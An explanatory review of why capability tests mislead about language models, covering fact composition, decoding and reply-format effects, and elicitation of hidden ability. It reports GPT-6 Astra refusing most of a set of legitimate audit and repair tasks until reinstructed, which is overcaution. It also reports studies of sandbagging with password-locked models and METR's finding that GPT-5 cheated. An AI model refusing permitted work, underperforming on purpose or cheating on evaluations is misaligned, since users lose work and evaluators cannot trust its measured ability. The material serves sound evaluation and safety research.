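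The model first memorised its training examples. When training continued far beyond that point, it started to answer two-hop questions it had never seen, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. A team that stopped training once the model had memorised its examples would therefore have reported that it could not combine facts. But even after very long training, the ability did not extend to facts that had appeared only on their own.

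Wang and colleagues traced the model's failure to combine isolated facts to its upper layers, which aren't trained to look up a fact that appears only on its own. Zhang and colleagues later found the same cause. When Wang's team made layers share parameters, as in a looped model, the model could combine the isolated facts too.

### Storing each fact twice

If the upper layers need their own copy of each fact, facts that a model can combine should take more parameters to store than facts it can only recall. Johnston and colleagues tested this by measuring how much information small transformers could store. Allen-Zhu and Li had found a storage limit of about 2 bits per parameter.

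The models had between 250,000 and 15 million parameters. They learned about up to 250,000 invented people, each with 17 relations to others, such as a mother or a boss. It takes log₂ N bits to pick out one person among N, so the relations contain

S = 17 × N × log₂ N

bits of information. A model that could use one stored copy for both look-ups would need S bits. With separate copies for the first and second look-up it would need 2S, and if it memorised the answer to every two-hop question separately it would need 17S. For 10,000 people, S is about 2.3 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the three methods would take about 1.1 million, 2.3 million and 19 million parameters, leaving aside names and other details.

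When the models had to answer immediately, the results best fitted storing two copies of the facts. With a chain of thought, they best fitted one copy, since a model that has written down the bridge can start again from its lower layers. The evidence is indirect. In these runs the models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter even for single facts, and the team could not find the bridge in the models' internal activations. The team considers the result stronger support for two copies than for the alternatives, but not conclusive.

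A very small model can therefore fail at two-hop questions because it has no room for the second copy. Johnston and colleagues also found that some of their smallest models got stuck memorising each two-hop answer separately, even though combining facts would have worked better. Lack of room probably doesn't explain the failure with Russ and Hay. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 16 billion bits, and the experiment added only 693 chains.

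### Moving a fact to another position

Venuto and Venuto got a small model, an eight-layer transformer similar to GPT-2, to combine isolated facts without changing its design. Their network of facts had 200 entities and 20 types of relation. They noticed that single facts and two-hop questions put the relevant relation in different positions. For example, "birthplace" comes third in the two-hop question "Russ, spouse, birthplace" but second in the single fact "Hay, birthplace, Showing".

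They therefore added a second version of every fact, with a meaningless placeholder that moved the fact to the position it would have as a second hop. These extra examples contained no new information and no new combinations. After long training, the model could combine the isolated facts as well as it combined the others. Without the extra examples, its accuracy on combinations of the isolated facts had stayed near zero.

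Venuto and Venuto then removed parts of the added data to find out which ones mattered. Moving only the isolated facts did not help, because the model also had to see the facts it had practised combining in the new position. Moving only some of the isolated facts gave partial success in this small network and none in a larger one. If the training data contained no two-hop examples, the model could not answer any two-hop questions, even with the identity bridge.

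The result shows that the failure in Wang and colleagues' experiment depended on a detail of how the facts were laid out. This overturns one reading of the experiment, that a standard transformer cannot apply a learned method of combining facts to new facts. Real text places facts in many positions and wordings, so the same remedy may not work for large models, as Venuto and Venuto acknowledge. In earlier work, Balesni and colleagues used 30 wordings of each fact, and their models still failed.

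### Learning only the answer or learning every token

Small experiments can also make a model look more capable than it would be under normal training. In many of them, including those by Wang et al. and Johnston et al., the model learns to predict only the answer. Zhang and Chen compared this with the usual training on every token in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026).

Zhang and Chen created two separate networks of 500 entities each. The training data included all 10,000 single facts from both networks, but two-hop sentences from only the first. They then tested whether models could answer two-hop questions about the second. An eight-layer transformer and two looped models almost never could, with either kind of training. Zhang and Chen therefore designed three looped models, called Baton, which pass the bridge (the entity that links the two facts) to the second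 loop in the form the model uses when it reads a word.

| Accuracy on two-hop questions about the second network | Answer only: peak | Answer only: end of training | Every token: peak | Every token: end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | 96–100% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 6–56% | 69% | 2–23% |
| Baton-Q₀ | 99% | 96–100% | 78% | 14–86% |

The peak figures are averages over several runs, and the end-of-training figures are ranges. Baton-H answered almost every question correctly when it was trained to predict only the answer, but none correctly when it was trained to predict every token.

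To complete the sentence "Russ's spouse's birthplace is Showing" in time, Baton-H has to work out that the spouse is "Hay" when it has just read "Russ's spouse's". Training on every token also requires it to predict the next word, "birthplace", at that point, and the same internal state cannot easily do both. When Zhang and Chen removed only this prediction from the training, Baton-H's peak accuracy rose from zero to between 81 and 98 per cent, depending on the run, though accuracy later fell again.

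Baton-Q₀ avoids the conflict by working out the bridge in a separate stream that makes no predictions. It learned to answer the questions under both kinds of training, but when it was trained on every token, its accuracy later declined. This was partly because many next words are unpredictable. Any of Hay's relations could follow "Russ's spouse's", and their frequencies depend on which sentences happen to be in the training set. Correcting for this raised average peak accuracy from 78 to 93 per cent but did not stop the decline. The model could still recall both facts as it lost the ability to combine them.

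The two kinds of training differ less clearly than they appear to in the table. When Zhang and Chen switched to another common way of encoding word positions, accuracy fell even for models trained to predict only the answer. The Baton models also have only about 3.4 million parameters and read sentences in a rigid format. Frontier models learn to combine facts even though they are pretrained to predict every token, so this objective cannot always prevent such learning. But a design that works when a small model is trained to predict only the answer may fail completely when the model is trained to predict every token, as language models are.

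### Seven sentences and a trillion tokens

Even a model trained on ordinary text with the usual objective may be too small for a test to be informative. *Physics of Language Models* covers 64 pretraining runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each on one or two trillion tokens of web text. An 8-billion-parameter run cost roughly $100,000. These models could not reliably answer a two-hop question about birth years that takes only seven sentences. Three sentences give people's birth years, and three more each state that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. The model then has to complete the seventh sentence with the birth year of someone in the second group.

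Guessing randomly among the three years would be right a third of the time, and most models scored within five percentage points of that. The transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50 per cent, but they lost most of this advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. The result was the same with other wordings and with other attributes, such as cities.

As a positive control, the models also had to find a birth year stated directly in the prompt. When the prompt contained no unrelated text, all of them scored at least 99 per cent, so the difficulty lay in the second hop. Because the facts were in the prompt, the result does not depend on how the models had stored them. However, the models had only just finished pretraining and answered without solved examples. Greenblatt's prompts included solved examples, which may bring out an ability that these tests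 missed.

If a skill barely appears after a trillion tokens, its absence from a smaller model trained on general text is no evidence about larger ones. GPT-6 Astra can follow about four or five hops, so these runs did not show a limit on transformers. The amount of training may matter as much as the number of parameters. Llama-3.1-8B is no larger than the biggest of these models but was trained on about 15 times as much text.

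Small models can learn to answer two-hop questions when their training data contain enough of them, as Wang and colleagues' data did. A failure after such training is more informative than one without it, because researchers know the model can learn the skill and can look for the condition that prevents it. But the result still applies most directly to models trained in the same way.

### The case for synthetic pretraining

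In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu draws a different lesson from the two-hop result. Ordinary pretraining leaves even expensive models close to guessing, so it cannot show which model design is better at this kind of reasoning. Scaling up would not solve the problem, because a run large enough for two hops would presumably still fail at three. He therefore recommends a "synthetic pretraining playground", in which models with fewer than 100 million parameters learn from artificial data rich enough to teach one skill well. Researchers then test the skill on new inputs. Each run costs between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as a large one.

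His evidence is that earlier results from the playground held up in the large runs. In the playground, models improved with *Canon layers*, a small addition that mixes each token's internal state with those of the three tokens before it. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, the gain was generally smaller than the variation between random seeds. But when he used better text and at least ten times as many tokens, the worst transformer with Canon layers beat the best one without them at every size, on an average of 13 standard benchmarks. With 8 billion parameters, it needed about 30 per cent fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge.

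The playground results had also predicted that a simple alternative to the transformer would match a more elaborate one once both had Canon layers. In the large runs, their benchmark averages were within 0.3 points. The medium-sized experiment on ordinary text had failed to detect a real gain from Canon layers that a much smaller, more artificial experiment had found. Allen-Zhu writes that this null result was not evidence against Canon layers, because the experiment was not sensitive enough to detect the gain.

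This is good evidence that small models can be useful for comparing designs, though it comes from the researcher who developed both the playground and the layers. The playground predicted which of two designs would learn better, but not that 8-billion-parameter models would still be near guessing on two-hop questions. On an artificial multi-hop task, transformers with Canon layers quickly became almost perfect, while the alternatives struggled to reach 99 per cent accuracy even with one or two hops. Nobody can yet check that ranking in the large runs, because none of those models has learned the skill well enough.

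Zhao and colleagues instead restrict a small model's training data until it fails, then infer that models trained on far more varied data have the same weakness. The success of Canon layers doesn't support that inference. A comparable check would add more operations, lengths and formats to the letter tasks step by step to see whether the failures persist.

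## Scores lowered by the reply format or the decoding mode

Researchers can also make a trained model look incapable by how they run it or word their request. Changing the settings may then raise its score several-fold without further training. This happened in November 2026 with Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 873 million parameters. It has a thinking mode, in which it writes a long chain of thought before its answer. The mode is off by default, so the model starts its answer directly, though it may still show its working.

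### A sixfold gain in mathematics

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra access to Qwen's weights (its parameters) and asked it to improve Qwen's maths without ordinary training. Astra changed about 0.016 per cent of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reported this as a roughly sixfold improvement.

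Both scores came from thinking mode. Small reasoning models often repeat remarks such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until they run out of tokens. The share of Qwen's replies that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens fell from 93 per cent before the edit to 33 per cent after it.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains how the edit worked. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning. The difference between the model's average internal states on the two versions gave a direction, u, in which the state moves during a loop. Astra then changed 64 columns of weights in each of two layers by the rule

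w′ = w − 6(u·w)u,

where w is a column and u has length 1. A column that used to push the state by an amount a towards looping now pushes it by 5a the other way. On practice problems, removing u from every column of the two layers raised accuracy from about 9 to 33 per cent, while removing a random direction gave only 12.5 per cent.

The edit therefore acts on repetition, and Takehi and colleagues wrote that it "lets the model finish answers it could already work out". They also tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, but its score rose only from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, calls this a fair negative control but points out that the team did not compare the edit with easier ways of stopping the loops, such as other decoding settings.

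A GitHub user made that comparison the day after the post appeared. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the user first reproduced the original result, with the unedited model scoring 7.2 per cent in thinking mode. The user then turned thinking off, applied Qwen's recommended settings for that mode and kept the same token limit. The unedited model now scored between 44.0 and 51.7 per cent, depending on how one counts answers. Only 6 of 2,000 replies ran out of tokens, compared with about 1,860 in thinking mode. The edited model's 48.1 per cent is more than six times the unedited model's score in thinking mode, but only 0.93 to 1.09 times its score with thinking off.

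Jonathan Coletti's separate replication covered all four combinations:

| MATH-500 score | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Model with Astra's edit | 50.2% | 43.6% |

The edit would raise the score by 4.4 points if each version were run in its better mode, but lower it by 2.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 4.3) if thinking were left off.

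Takehi and colleagues replied that they had tested "a reasonable setting where the model loops", and that turning thinking off "does not fix the weights". This is a good defence of the experiment as a demonstration that Astra can find and repair a fault, since the fault has to be present first. But it doesn't make 7.9 per cent a fair measure of the model's mathematical ability. Goedecke (2026) wrote in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that the model was not "bad at mathematics" in a pure capabilities sense.

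The team's settings also differed from Qwen's recommendations for thinking mode. The team used a limit of 32,768 tokens, while Qwen advises 81,920 for competition maths. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to 0.6, while Qwen advises 1.0 for most uses. Nobody has reported a run with the recommended values, so it is unclear how much of the looping they would have prevented.

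### Finishing an answer and getting it right

The score with thinking off is a fairer baseline, but Qwen may be able to do better. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, fine-tuned small sets of the model's weights on correct answers that the model had written with thinking off. The fine-tuned models stopped reasoning sooner. With thinking off, they scored about the same as the original, which suggests that the training taught them little mathematics.

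Syed then ran several versions in thinking mode with the original limit of 32,768 tokens. If only finished replies count, the score is a product:

score = P(finished) × P(correct | finished).

| Version, in thinking mode | Replies finished | Correct among those finished | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 67.8% | 76.8% | 52.1% |
| Syed's edit of 1,398 weights | 87.6% | 52.2% | 45.7% |
| Astra's edit with a larger edit by Syed at half strength | 91.8% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

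The two single edits got similar scores for opposite reasons. Astra's edit let the model think for a long time, and the model was usually right when it finished. Syed's edit made the model finish early and get more answers wrong. The figures for finished replies don't measure ability on all 500 problems, because a model probably finishes the easier ones more often.

The combined version beat every score reported with thinking off, so long reasoning seems to help this model once it can stop looping. Syed suggests that Astra's edit may also have improved the reasoning itself.

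The token limit can reverse the ranking of the two edits. With a limit of 4,096 tokens instead of 32,768, Astra's edit would have scored 6.7 per cent and Syed's 39.5. In the GitHub user's test, even the unedited model with thinking off fell to 30 per cent with a limit of 8,000 tokens. A single score for "mathematical ability" doesn't show which mode and token limit were used.

### Refusing a task that needs a choice

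Wording can affect scores as much as the decoding mode does. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to examine small neural networks that predict whether a patient with bleeding around the brain will die within a month. They trained the networks on simulated patients, so they knew what Astra should find. The training records for one network left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, and the network learned to underestimate these women's risk.

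In audit tasks, Astra had to find groups whose predicted risk was higher or lower than their other characteristics implied. In repair tasks, it had to correct the network by editing its weights. Astra could reply only once per run, and the default instruction was just "Answer the user's request."

Astra declined 17 of these 21 tasks. It wrote, for example, that nobody can say what a patient's other characteristics imply without a reference for comparison, and that a network whose output varies continuously with age cannot change its predictions only for people over 65. Both points are mathematically correct, but a human auditor would normally choose a sensible reference, or accept an approximate repair, and continue.

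Liu and Yang then added a paragraph to the instruction without changing any of the prompts. They told Astra that there was no one to ask, that it should choose the most defensible option wherever the request left something open, and that it should give the closest approximation if an exact answer was impossible. Astra declined none of the next 24 tasks.

Liu and Yang attribute the refusals to Astra's preference for settling an open choice by asking a question. When the format prevents this, they say, Astra argues that the task cannot be done. This is plausible, and published guidance for GPT-6 models mentions their tendency to ask. But Liu and Yang never tested a version in which Astra could ask. The single-reply limit also applied under both instructions, so that limit alone can't explain the refusals. The new paragraph made several changes at once, including a ban on disclaimers, so it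 is unclear which mattered.

### What the new instruction did not fix

Astra's refusals had hidden a partial ability to audit. Without tools, it now found the biased group in two of three runs, though it put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. It did worse at repair, choosing the wrong group all three times when it had to find the group itself before correcting the network.

The instruction also made little difference on another task, in which Astra had to describe what a network computes. In four of six runs with each instruction, Astra recovered a relationship that the researchers had planted in networks with 3,457 weights. However, its descriptions of networks with no planted relationship did become more accurate.

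Some of the new answers were useless. Liu and Yang asked Astra to raise the group's log-odds of death by exactly 1.6 without changing anyone else's. The log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. A continuous network cannot change the log-odds by 0 for patients just below 65 and by 1.6 for patients just above. The largest error for any patient must therefore be at least 0.8. In all three runs, Astra reached that minimum by adding 0.8 to every patient's log-odds. This satisfies a criterion that Astra had chosen, but it leaves the gap between the women farmers and everyone else unchanged.

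When the prompt stated a reference to address Astra's objection, Astra raised a false alarm every time it audited a control network without the planted bias.

Liu and Yang recommend counting refusals separately from wrong answers. Their audits without a stated reference show why:

| Instruction and tools | Found the biased group | Declined to audit the biased network | False alarms on the unbiased network |
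|---|---|---|---|
| Default, no tools | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| New instruction, no tools | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| New instruction, with a calculator | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Astra declined the audits in the first row, so counting refusals as errors makes it look unable to detect the bias. It also declined all three audits of the unbiased network under the default instruction, which gave it a perfect record of no false alarms. Neither score is evidence about its ability to audit, because it did not attempt any of these audits.

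### An easier and a harder test of the same knowledge

Hu and Frank (2024) had already measured the effect of such side requirements in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They took the idea of task demands from developmental psychology and compared easier and harder ways of testing the same knowledge. For grammar, the easier method compares the probabilities that a model gives to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. The harder method asks the model which sentence is better, so it also has to understand the question and express its judgement as an answer. For reasoning problems, they compared choosing between given answers with producing one.

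The harder testing methods gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. For example, suppose that a large and a small model both know the answer to 80 per cent of the questions, but the large one can handle the question format 95 per cent of the time and the small one only 60 per cent. Without lucky guesses, they would score 76 and 48 per cent. A researcher who used only the harder method would conclude that the small model knew much less.

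Qwen's thinking mode may be a recent example of such a demand. According to its documentation, Qwen3.5-0.8B is more prone to getting stuck in loops than related models. Comparing model sizes in thinking mode would therefore partly measure whether each model can stop generating.

An easier test method is not always more accurate. A list of possible answers, as in the multiple-choice versions of reversed questions, lets a model eliminate the wrong ones or guess. And if a test is meant to show how well a model will answer people in conversation, it should also measure whether the model can understand a question and reply to it.

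### When the format shows a real limit

Some changes to a test give the model something it lacks. In the study by Liu and Yang, Astra often said in its failed descriptions of larger networks that it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. It instead used an approximation around one typical patient. When the researchers supplied a calculator that could run code, Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, even when the network had 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the calculator gave it the network's predictions but not the weights.

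This shows that Astra could work out how to investigate a network but could not do enough arithmetic without a calculator. That failure doesn't matter to a hospital that can provide one, but it is a real limit for someone who pastes the weights into a chat with no tools, and rewording the request did not remove it. By contrast, almost any user can turn off Qwen's thinking mode, add a paragraph of instructions, or add filler tokens to a prompt.

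Confusing the two conditions can also make a model look more capable than it is. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objected that the summary by Takehi and colleagues mixed experiments in which Astra only read raw weights with others in which it wrote Python programs. Astra wrote programs in the experiment where it repaired Qwen, so the repair is not evidence that it could have found the fault just by reading the weights.

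Astra still had difficulty with the repair, even with the new instruction and the calculator. It raised the women farmers' log-odds by about 1.49, close to the target of 1.6, but changed other patients' by 0.2 on average, more than the request allowed. A short script that Liu and Yang wrote for comparison found a better repair in a fifth of a second, with changes of 1.51 and 0.13. Neither a refusal nor a lack of computing tools explains why Astra did not find such a repair.

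## Recovering an ability known to be present

Turning off Qwen's thinking mode was enough to show that the model was better at maths than its first score suggested, but most disputes over failed tests are harder to settle. If no new prompt or setting raises the score, the model may lack the ability, or researchers may not have found the right *elicitation*, meaning the prompting, tools, token budget or training that brings out a model's best performance. To judge an elicitation method, researchers need to try it on a model known to have the ability.

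In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Entering the password proves that the ability is there. The researchers can then try to recover it without the password, and they know what score a full recovery would reach.

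The team says that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt would make the model exhibit it. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator is a reasonable way to test whether it can translate French words, but giving it a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the capability.

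### How many demonstrations it takes

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks. They then fine-tuned these models, without the password, on demonstrations (problems paired with good answers).

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Recovery with good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Most of the ability, often from one demonstration |
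| Competition maths | 12,500 | Most of the ability, often from one demonstration |
| Explaining errors in programs | 3,726 | Quick improvement, but well short of the score with the password |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Most of the ability, from a few hundred demonstrations |

The researchers suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations because each answer is so short. A single letter gives the model less information than a whole program about the kind of answer it should give, and is easier to memorise. The gap on the third task probably arose because the locked model could not imitate the reference explanations well. The locked model came very close to the full score when the demonstrations came from the strong model whose answers it had learned to give with the password.

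Demonstrations in one area also unlocked abilities in others. After 512 demonstrations from one branch of maths, models did as well on the other branches as if they had seen demonstrations from all of them. When a model was locked on both maths and programming, demonstrations of one recovered its ability in the other, even when each had its own password. Transfer between subjects was less consistent on the multiple-choice questions.

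Fine-tuning might easily undo a lock only because fine-tuning created it, so the team also trained models with 18 million parameters from scratch, with the lock present from the start. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations, but the total was still small.

### When nobody can supply a good answer

Poor demonstrations recovered much less of the ability. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their score with the password, however many demonstrations they were given. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic had fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A model may have abilities that demonstrations from a less capable model do not bring out.

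Reinforcement learning needs only a way to recognise a correct answer, not demonstrations. In the simplest version, the locked model wrote 640 answers in each round, and the team fine-tuned it on the best 64. After up to 50 rounds, this recovered most of the ability to write programs and explain errors. The method failed when the locked model started out too weak. On maths, a model that imitated the small Pythia-1B almost never reached a correct answer, so the training had few correct answers to reinforce.

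If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts produces about six correct answers per round, but one that succeeds once in 100,000 has a 73 per cent chance of producing none in all 32,000 attempts, even if a password would make it answer correctly every time. Fine-tuning such a model first on a few mediocre demonstrations often helped, presumably because it then produced some correct answers to learn from.

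### Later tests of recovery methods

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared more elicitation methods, using password-locked models and others locked in a different way. Like Greenblatt and colleagues, they found that fine-tuning on a few demonstrations was effective. Later studies that reused their models and prompts show that how well elicitation works depends a good deal on the task and the model.

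In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams of researchers. *Sandbagging* means doing badly on purpose to hide one's ability. One team prepared five models and locked two of them, Cedar and Oak, on some tasks. The other team, which didn't know the password, had to work out which models were locked.

Prompting misled the second team because many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the scores of unlocked models as much as those of locked ones. When the rules later allowed training, the team chose one worked answer by Claude Opus 4 for each task and fine-tuned each model on it repeatedly. On every task, Cedar then did better than it had with the password. Oak was locked only on a set of hacking challenges, which the team did not have time to train on. In a later experiment, one demonstration raised Oak's score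 on those challenges by 35 percentage points.

Training on demonstrations from other tasks did not recover Oak's hacking ability. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered nothing from either model, although it had worked in earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data closer to the test. Adding random noise to the weights, which might disrupt a lock, was unreliable. At the best noise level, the locked models' scores rose on average to 1.09 times the original where they were underperforming and 1.04 times where they were not.

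*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) compares several methods on the same tests, mostly using models whose prompt gave them a reason to answer wrongly. The table gives their scores on MMLU.

| Elicitation method | Mistral-24B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
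| None | 24% | 27% | 47% | 17% |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 16% | 73% | 51% | 20% |
| Writing the start of the reply | 31% | 68% | 42% | 28% |
| Random noise in the weights | 33% | 56% | 46% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning a small adapter | 65% | 57% | 60% | 74% |
| Retraining selected attention heads | 71% | 70% | 64% | 77% |

The last row is the team's own method. An attention head is one of the many parallel units through which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. Niyigaba and colleagues recorded the heads' outputs on 400 questions and linked heads whose outputs varied together. They looked for heads that lost the most links to their usual group when the model had a reason to fail. They switched these heads off and then trained a small replacement for each,

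z′ = gz + u(v·z),

where z is the head's original output. Training adjusts g, u and v. Because g and u start at zero, the head starts switched off, and training restores only what helps the model give the demonstrated answers.

Of the methods that changed the weights, this one gave the best results, and it varied less between runs than ordinary fine-tuning. Solved examples in the prompt worked slightly better than this method on Qwen, but much worse than no elicitation on Mistral. An evaluator who tried only one method could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about one of these models.

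Fine-tuning also looks less dependable in *The Elicitation Game* than in the earlier studies. One of the paper's password-locked models scored 58 per cent with five solved examples in the prompt, but only 28 per cent after the whole model was fine-tuned. A model locked in the other way scored 27 per cent with solved examples and 58 per cent after fine-tuning. The study's main benchmarks are multiple-choice, the format for which Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of demonstrations, and this may explain part of the difference from the earlier studies.

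*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes another new method, which requires no training. Inserting a stored context that contains a password fully restored the ability in three models. A wrong password worked as well as the right one, but leaving out the symbols around the password reduced recovery to 60–70 per cent. The method may therefore depend on knowing roughly what a password looks like.

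### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning can also teach a model an ability it lacked, so a higher score after training does not show that the original test was wrong. With a password-locked model, researchers know the ability was there, but they still have to find out whether training revealed it or taught it again.

The number of demonstrations a model needs helps show whether it already had an ability. One solved programming problem cannot teach all the skill needed to solve hundreds of different ones, so a model that can solve them after seeing a single example must have had most of the skill already. The models that failed the question about Russ's spouse had seen 13,500 examples of two-hop questions answered without written steps, so a little more of the same training would probably not have revealed a hidden ability.

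The argument that demonstrations recover an existing ability is stronger with a comparison model that lacks it. If the same demonstrations improve that model just as much, they are probably teaching the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment includes a rough comparison of this kind. They trained Pythia-1B to attempt the tasks using the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems, or about 380 for programming. Pythia-1B remained a poor programmer, while the locked model recovered most of its programming skill from one demonstration. But Pythia-1B is smaller and may learn more slowly, so a model of the same size and design that had never acquired the skill would be a better comparison.

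Some of the unlocked models that Taylor and colleagues used for comparison also improved. One gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions from a single demonstration. At tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100 per cent, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the moves it had been shown. This success was spurious, and it shows that improvement after a few demonstrations does not always mean the ability was already present.

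Oak gained 35 points on the hacking challenges, which is more than the lock had removed, since the password raised its score by only 13. The other 22 points may reflect ability that the password did not bring out, or something the model learned from the demonstration. They may also be partly luck, because the procedure chose the stage of training with the largest improvement on the test itself. A fairer procedure would choose that stage using one set of questions and measure the score on another.

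Teaching is a less likely explanation when a model improves at a task unrelated to its training example. After training on one science answer, Cedar gained 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 at tic-tac-toe. The science answer contained no winning moves, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. But such a gain does not prove that anyone had locked the model. A Llama model that had never been locked gained 10 points on reasoning tasks after training on one programming answer, as much as it gained from a demonstration of those tasks. The change of format may have helped it, as it did in some cases in the previous section.

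The best evidence that a method reveals an ability comes from changes that supply no correct answers. When Niyigaba and colleagues wrote the start of GPT-OSS's reply, the model scored 42 per cent on MMLU with the selected heads on and 59 per cent with them off. Switching off heads cannot add the knowledge needed to answer the questions. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads gave inconsistent results and often lowered scores. When the model was trying to answer correctly, switching off the selected heads lowered its score by at most 1.25 points. Greenblatt and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers slightly raised the locked model's score on two of the four tasks, though much less than good demonstrations did.

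An ordinary model has no password to check, and no single measurement shows whether training unlocked an ability or taught it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) argues that neither accuracy nor the number of examples cleanly separates the two. A hidden ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training, and both scores can rise with more training data. The results above fit this view, since tic-tac-toe took one demonstration to teach while MMLU took hundreds to unlock.

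Researchers have a similar dispute about reinforcement learning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that training elicits a capability if it makes the model more reliable at behaviour it could already reach, and creates one if it expands what the model can reach. Researchers can test this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. A model that is right once in a hundred attempts on average has a 99 per cent chance of at least one correct answer in 500, so training that makes it right every time may have added only reliability.

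Many recent studies conclude that reinforcement learning does little more than recover abilities a model already has. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports evidence against this, from one model in one subject. Its training method improved results on new competition problems even when the models had many attempts. But this test can mistake a hidden ability for a new one, because a well-locked password-locked model might fail 500 times in a row and still have the ability.

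The distinction matters when deciding whether a published failure was spurious, because that depends on what the model could do before training. It matters less to someone worried about misuse of a model that anyone can fine-tune, because an ability that takes one demonstration to teach is almost as accessible as one the model already has.

### What rules and evaluators require

Official guidance on dangerous capabilities now covers elicitation. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired its chapter on safety and security. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their methods should minimise the risk of underrating a model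 or being deceived by it, and should match both what people likely to misuse the model could do and how the company expects people to use it. These methods include fine-tuning, better prompts, more computation when the model answers, and software tools.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary, and companies may show that they comply with the law in other ways. The European Commission's powers to enforce the underlying rules began in August 2026. The requirement to match likely misusers is sensible because a test that uses only a plain prompt gives little evidence of what a skilled attacker could do with tools and a large budget.

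*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tests a new model. METR first tries the model on a small set of development tasks, where it chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its work) and adjusts the setup to fix what it calls "spurious failures". It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. Using separate sets prevents staff from adjusting the setup to suit the test tasks. Afterwards, they check whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated.

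Deciding which failures to fix takes judgement. In its guidelines on elicitation, METR warns that results may be too low if an easily fixed weakness does not show up as a recognisable failure, and too high if evaluators wrongly treat a real failure as spurious. Suppose a model keeps giving up halfway through a programming task. If an evaluator tells it to continue and it finishes, the wording of the prompt may have caused the original failure. If the evaluator also points out a bug in the model's code, they have supplied part of the ability being tested.

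Evaluators must also consider whether a model is deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but it also found many cases of cheating, which would raise the model's score. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

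### Why the results are lower bounds

A genuine success shows that a model can do a task, while a failure shows only that the methods tried so far did not bring out the ability. If S(m) is the model's true score with elicitation method m, its best possible score is at least

max S(m) over all the methods tried.

Trying another method can raise this maximum but never lower it, so evaluators treat such scores as lower bounds, as Ward and colleagues did with their estimates of silent reasoning. The bound holds only if the successes are genuine and the scores are accurate. Memorised answers, cheating, or picking the luckiest of many runs can push a measured score above the model's real ability. If the method includes training, the bound applies to what the model can do after training, which may be more than it could do before.

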